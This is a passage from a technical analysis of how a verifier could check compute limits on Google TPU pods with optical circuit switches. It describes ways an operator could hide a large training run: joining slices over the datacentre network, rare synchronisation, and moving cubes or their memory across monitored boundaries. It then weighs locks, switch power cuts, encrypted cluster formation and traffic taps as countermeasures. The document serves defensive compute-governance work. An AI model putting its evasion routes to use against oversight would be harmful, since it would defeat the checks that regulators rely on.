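All but one of these methods still need fast links inside each group. Each Covenant-72B participant spread the model over eight GPUs in one place, and each of Google's learners trained in the conventional way on its own block of TPUs. The exception is *Agora* (2026), which splits the model among participants on the internet, so that each holds only one stage. In 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using about 5% of the computation in Covenant-72B by the same estimate as before. On the published evidence, rare synchronisation can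 replace the fast links between a few large groups for models of up to at least 72 billion parameters, but it has not yet replaced the fast links within groups for models of that size.

This evidence suggests that the operator could train one model on both slices with only brief connections between them. But these runs used gaps shorter than 5,000 seconds. If the operator had to join the slices for 12 seconds every 20 minutes, the interval in Covenant-72B, hourly random checks would have only a 0.07% chance of missing every connection.

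### Connections that the port maps miss

The operator can combine the two slices much more easily through the datacentre network, which also connects their host computers. A slice of 32 cubes has 512 hosts. If each could send 10 Gbit/s (an assumed figure), together they would send 640 GB/s, and 2 TB of weights would cross in about three seconds. The optical route needs about ten seconds to form a new torus before any data can move. The datacentre network would be quicker for a single exchange, and it wouldn't interrupt either job. The mirrors would never move, so a complete and accurate history from all 48 switches would show two separate slices for the whole month.

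Google has trained its own models across pods in this way, without trying to hide it. PaLM used two pods, but the clearest case is Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models. According to Google's report on those models, Gemini Ultra trained on TPU v4 pods in several datacentres, and Google's network was fast enough for the pods to synchronise conventionally, without DiLoCo or a similar method. To a verifier with only the pods' port maps, that training run would have looked like unrelated clusters, none larger than 4,096 chips.

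Infrequent synchronisation makes such a run harder to notice because it needs little bandwidth. The simulated requirement of 0.84 Gbit/s was for a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size and shrinks in proportion to step length, a model with a trillion parameters and ten-second steps would need about 17 Gbit/s, whereas a single ICI link carries 400 Gbit/s. Spread over 512 hosts, the 17 Gbit/s is about 33 Mbit/s per host, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary traffic such as training data and checkpoints. This is a rough extrapolation well beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

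A verifier could overlook the syncer that receives updates from every learner in Decoupled DiLoCo. After each step, a learner copies its model from its TPUs to the memory of their hosts, which send a fragment of it to the syncer over the datacentre network. The syncer runs on machines with ordinary processors and no AI chips. These machines therefore appear in neither the optical port maps nor an inventory of AI chips.

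Such a job can also change size without any change to the topology of its slices. In one test, Douillard and colleagues raised the number of learners from 4 to 16 for part of the run, which cut training time by 38% with the same total computation. An operator could likewise declare a job on four slices and let other slices contribute at night, with each slice's topology unchanged and correctly declared.

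Zu and colleagues note that Google manages the datacentre network separately from the pod, so the Pod Manager's records don't cover it. The datacentre network has its own optical switches, but their port maps show only which large groups of packet switches are connected. Many machines share each connection, and the maps don't show which of them are exchanging data.

The table sets out what a verifier would need to detect each way of combining two slices that the operator has declared separate.

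| How the operator combines the slices | What the port maps show | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| One torus for the whole job | One large slice | Port maps at a few random times |
| Brief optical connections | Two slices, with occasional links between them | A complete history from all 48 switches |
| The datacentre network, at every step | Two separate slices | Evidence of heavy traffic between the hosts |
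| The datacentre network, with rare synchronisation | Two separate slices | Evidence of what the hosts exchange, since the volume may look normal |
| Checkpoints in shared storage | Two separate slices | Evidence about who can read the storage |

Splitting is therefore more worrying than hiding, although optical switches are only a small part of the reason. A verifier with a complete and truthful connection history can establish the largest group of chips that the ICI joined at any moment, and would always catch the two-slice trick. That is enough to enforce a limit on the size of a slice but not on the size of a training run, because several slices may be working on the same model through their hosts. Unless the operator can provide evidence about the datacentre network, a cautious verifier should count all the slices whose hosts can reach one another as one potential cluster.

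## Locks, limits and traffic taps where port records are not enough

A signed connection history shows which light paths existed, but the verifier reads it afterwards, and it doesn't show what the chips sent. The operator and verifier could also agree to restrict the network by requiring the verifier's consent for some connections, or to observe the data itself. The locks described here are extrapolated from TPU v4's published figures. The encryption and boundary-tap schemes come from existing proposals that were not designed around optical switches.

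### Locking the port map

The crudest lock is a freeze, which stops all mirrors from moving for a set period, such as a month. The verifier checks the port map once and then needs only evidence that no mirror has moved since.

A freeze would remove the switches' main benefit, which is high availability for large jobs. Zu and colleagues compared how often jobs of different sizes could run on Google's older static pods and on TPU v4. Availability fell steeply on the static pods as jobs approached 1,024 chips, but stayed high on TPU v4 up to about 50 cubes, or 3,200 chips. Routing around failed switches raised TPU v4's availability to 99.98%.

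A frozen pod would behave more like a static one, because no other cube could take the place of a failed one. About 0.08% of a pod's machines fail each day. If each repair took a day (an assumption), a machine would work 99.92% of the time, and a slice of m machines would be complete for this share of the time:

0.9992ᵐ

A 960-chip slice, with 240 machines, would be complete 83% of the time, and a 3,072-chip slice, with 768 machines, would be complete 54% of the time. Cable failures and planned maintenance would lower both figures.

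A lock that only stops separate groups from joining reduces availability much less. Suppose the operator divides the pod into four groups of 16 cubes, each running a 960-chip slice on 15 cubes and keeping one spare. If each spare can replace a failed cube only in its own group, each slice is complete about 98% of the time, and all four are complete at once 93% of the time. If the groups can share their four spares, all four are complete 99.9% of the time.

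To enforce this, each switch's controller would store a table that assigns every port to a group. Of the 4,096 connections a switch could make, only 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 stay within a group. The controller would make these 1,024 on the operator's command alone and reject any other connection unless the command also carried the verifier's signature. The signature should cover the ports, an expiry time and a nonce from the switch.

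| Change | If the rule limits slice size | If the rule separates groups |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a connection | free | free |
| Forming a new slice within a group | free | free |
| Using a group's own spare cube | free | free |
| Using a cube from a shared pool | free once the failed cube is disconnected | free once the operator has wiped the cube's memory |
| Joining two groups | needs a signature | needs a signature |
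| Connecting a spare port | needs a signature | needs a signature |

The verifier could sign every change instead. At 50,000 changes a day, it would receive a request every 1.7 seconds on average, which a computer could handle easily. But a verifier outage would then stop the operator from starting new multi-cube jobs or replacing failed cubes. With the narrower lock, an outage would delay only mergers between groups.

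A lock prevents a forbidden connection, whereas a port history can only reveal it later. But the lock depends on the same controller firmware and calibration table as a signed port map, so the same tricks would defeat both.

### The switch as a physical barrier

Jouppi and colleagues describe an "air gap" between slices. The term usually means that no cable joins two systems, but here the fibres of both slices end in the same switch, and one command can connect them within milliseconds. The separation therefore depends on how well that command is controlled.

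Cutting power to the optical switches makes a limit on connections between cubes much stronger. The mirrors in Palomar switches lose their positions without power, and Urata and colleagues explain that the mirror packages have angled windows partly to prevent light from coupling between fibres when the mirrors have no voltage. Switching off all 48 switches should therefore split a TPU v4 pod into 64 separate cubes. An inspector could confirm that the switches are off by checking and sealing the power supply, without trusting any firmware.

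This would end every job larger than a cube and remove the optical links that close a single cube's rings, so it suits a dispute or a temporary ban on large jobs, not normal operation. With a robotic patch panel, cutting the robot's power and locking its cabinet would instead freeze the port map while jobs continued.

### Chips that communicate only with approved partners

Encryption moves the restriction from the switches to the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI hardware, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the version that matters here, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data enters or leaves the chip. They call the procedure for connecting such chips encrypted cluster formation:

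1. The operator declares which chips may send data to which others, using a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the chips to which its own chip will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside body that first approves the request or from a table stored locally.
4. It creates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved partner, and sends the copies out.
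5. Each partner decrypts its copy, can check that the sender has approval, and loads the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

The chips then encrypt everything they send. If the outside body handles step 3, it learns which chips belong to each cluster before work starts and can set limits on bandwidth or time. It can also confine a training run to a fixed set of chips, which for a TPU pod would have to include some spares.

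The optical path matters less under this scheme because a connection alone no longer gives a chip access to the data. If a switch secretly connected group A to group B, the chips in B would receive data that they couldn't decrypt. The same applies to a swapped fibre, a splitter or a hidden second switch. Someone monitoring the fibre could still learn when the chips communicated and how much they sent, but not the content. If the interlock also covers the chip's connection to its host computer, the restriction extends to the datacentre network, which locks on the optical switches can't control.

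The number of keys depends on how the chips communicate. If each of 4,096 chips sends only to its six neighbours, the guarantee processors must deliver 24,576 encrypted keys. If every chip sends directly to every other, they must deliver about 16.8 million. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central approval service could reduce this work. They also use one session key per sender instead of one per pair, since AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. But an attacker who breaks into one guarantee processor can then read data from every chip whose key it holds and imitate those chips. Having each sender occasionally sign with its permanent key would limit the imitation.

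Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, or an equivalent amount of dedicated hardware. Retrofitting would be harder for TPU clusters than for many GPU clusters. The most promising retrofit in their report replaces the network card, but ICI links leave the TPU chip directly, so a new card would protect only the datacentre network.

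Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that stay sealed, and they note that a failed device causes more trouble in a grid like Google's than in a system where every chip connects to a central switch. At TPU v4's failure rate, a machine would fail inside an enclosure around a whole cube about every 78 days. The optical switches could swap in another cube, but the operator would lose 64 chips until someone opened the enclosure. Smaller enclosures would take fewer chips out of use but add more devices to inspect.

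Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The scheme also does not restrict chips that have no guarantee processor, so the verifier would still need an inventory.

### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

A verifier can also leave the network unrestricted and check what goes in and out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

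1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
2. A processor supplied by the verifier hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else has leaked.
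4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks whether it produces the same output.

Some header fields need random values. Each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. With this design, the two sides have to inspect the splitters, which are simple optical parts without any logic, but they don't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

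The main assumption is that no other data channel leaves the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others, including protection against radio signals and messages sent over power lines. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with cheap materials. For larger sites, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that serving language models on 200,000 GPUs produces about 600 Gbit/s of traffic at the boundary. Equipment to handle 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the price of the datacentre. This excludes physical security and the facility that repeats the computations.

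The gateway is meant to keep the results of an undeclared job from leaving unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. The largest gap is in the models' own answers. Repeated computations don't always match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak roughly 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days.

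A leak of that size could also help separate sites train together. One Covenant-72B update was about 2 GB, based on the compression ratio its team reported and assuming four bytes per uncompressed value. Sending it at 40 Mbit/s would take less than seven minutes. But the operator would need most of its chips to generate the answers that hid the update, leaving few for training. Making computation more exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and several research groups have made progress on that. Hidden messages in incoming data are still unrestricted, because users can type anything.

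### When the switches can move the boundary

A boundary tap needs a fixed boundary. Cankaya's system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the equipment inside one air gap a monitored unit and lets the operator and the verifier negotiate its size. The design doesn't tap the network inside the unit, because that traffic is far heavier than the traffic crossing the boundary, tolerates little delay, and consists of numbers that mean little without context.

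Now let the unit be 16 cubes of a TPU v4 pod, with a gateway on the links from their host computers. The operator can move its boundary in three ways:

- The switches join one of the 16 cubes to a cube outside the unit. Data then crosses the boundary over the ICI without passing through the gateway. Two ICI links can carry 800 Gbit/s in each direction, more than Cankaya's estimate for the whole 200,000-GPU site.
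- The switches move a cube into another unit's slice, but its hosts stay wired to the first unit's gateway. That gateway still hashes the traffic, but the verifier attributes it to the wrong unit.
- A cube works in one unit in the morning and another in the afternoon, and keeps its memory. An Ironwood cube has about 12 TB of memory (1.77 petabytes divided by 144), so it could carry a large model across the boundary although the two units were never connected.

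The remedy is to draw each unit's boundary around the wiring instead of the current port map, so that the unit contains every chip its optical switches could reach. In a standard TPU v4 pod, that means all 4,096 chips. If the operator uses spare ports to connect two pods, both belong in the same unit. The switches' mirrors can then move without changing what crosses the boundary.

Larger units hide more activity from the verifier, which cannot see inside them. Cankaya's note on taps warns that a TPU pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending any traffic through a tap between pods. If the verifier needs smaller units, a lock on the switches could keep their boundaries fixed, and the operator would have to wipe a cube's memory before moving it to another unit.

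### Tapping the optical links

To see inside a pod, the verifier would have to tap the links that run through the optical switches. A full TPU v4 pod has 6,144 of them, and each can send 50 GB/s:

6,144 × 50 GB/s ≈ 307 TB/s

At that rate, a day's traffic would be 26.5 exabytes. Hashing it all would be possible in principle. Cankaya assumes one $5,000 programmable chip for every 400 Gbit/s, or about $31 million for a pod. But a hash is useful only if the operator can later produce the original data, and nobody could store that much.

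Cankaya therefore suggests putting a splitter on every link and using a small optical switch to select one signal at random, so the operator can't predict which data the verifier will capture. If the operator labels each transfer with its job and training step, the secure facility can repeat that part of the computation and compare the results. Sampling 0.01% of a pod's peak traffic would yield 31 GB/s, or 2.7 petabytes a day, which is manageable if the verifier deletes most of it after checking. Palomar can't do the sampling itself because its mirrors send the whole beam to one port.

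The selectors fit TPU v4's layout neatly. Each optical switch handles 64 connections, each connection uses two fibres, and each fibre carries light in both directions:

64 × 2 × 2 = 256 signals per switch

Cankaya prices a 256-way selector, with a processing chip and other parts, at about $25,000. One for each of the 48 switches would cost $1.2 million. This scales up an estimate for GPU clusters, where each direction has its own fibre, so the real figure could be higher.

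Sharing a fibre between two directions makes tapping harder. A four-port splitter can send each direction to its own detector, but any light it reflects mixes with the signal coming the other way. Google's specification for Palomar allows reflections of less than 0.02% of the light, and a splitter would have to reflect similarly little. The splitter also can't be near both transmitters, so at least one signal reaches it only after crossing the switch. For ordinary 400 Gbit/s transceivers, Cankaya calculates that a detector behind a 10% splitter would have between 0.3 dB too little light and 2.7 dB to spare. Subtracting Palomar's worst-case loss of 2 dB gives between 2.3 dB too little and 0.7 dB to spare. More sensitive detectors gain 5 to 8 dB, so they could probably still read the signal.

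The working link loses light too. Diverting 10% of it costs:

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 dB

Imperfections and splices can raise the tap's loss to 0.76 dB. With the switch's 2 dB, 53% of the light remains instead of 63%, before losses in the circulators and connectors. Cankaya calls Google's optics particularly unsuited to passive taps for these reasons. Citing measurements from Meta's datacentres, he expects even a loss of about half a decibel to increase link failures noticeably across a large fleet. A TPU v4 pod has 6,144 optical links, and about three fail every ten days at the current rate. If taps made failures ten times as common, about three would fail every day, and each could interrupt a job. A 5% splitter would add only 0.22 dB of loss before imperfections, but would halve the light at the detector. The operator could also use transceivers with separate fibres for each direction,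 but the pod would then need twice as many switches.

Even perfect taps would miss most of the pod's links, because three-quarters of its direct connections are copper cables or circuit-board traces inside the cubes. Each fibre also carries only half of a link's data, so the selector might have to capture two fibres at once. Cankaya lists data spread over several fibres as an unsolved problem.

Tapping also conflicts with encrypted cluster formation, because samples of encrypted traffic can't be read unless someone keeps the keys. Google's TPUs don't currently encrypt their links, according to Cankaya. If they did, the guarantee processors would have to store old session keys and release them only to the secure facility.

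### Comparing the measures

The costs below are estimates from the sources or extrapolations from them. Each measure also needs an inventory of the site, because none of them covers chips in an undeclared building.

| Measure | What it can prove | Main cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed connection history | Which optical connections existed | Reveals the size and timing of jobs | Switch firmware, calibration tables and cabling records |
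| Lock on joining groups | No slice outgrew its group | Less sharing of spare cubes | The same as for a connection history |
| Power cut to the mirror switches | No optical link joined two cubes | Ends all jobs larger than a cube | Its own seals and inspectors |
| Encrypted cluster formation | Only approved chips could read the data | New hardware, and about 3% of computing power | Guarantee processors, enclosures and the issuer of the keys |
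| Boundary taps | Outgoing data matched the declared work, apart from small leaks | About 0.01% of the site's price, plus guards and repeat computations | Its own hash processors and the monitoring of the site |
| Taps on optical links | Samples of the traffic matched the declared work | At least $1.2 million per pod, and more link failures | Its own detectors and the placement of the splitters |

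The last column matters most when the operator is Google. A lock or a connection history then relies on electronics made by the company under inspection, as would encryption if Google built the guarantee processors. Taps rely mainly on equipment that the verifier can supply. For a pod like TPU v4, a boundary tap around everything the switches can reach looks like the best first step, since it is cheap and leaves the optical links unchanged. A lock would be worth adding if the rule concerns groups smaller than a pod.
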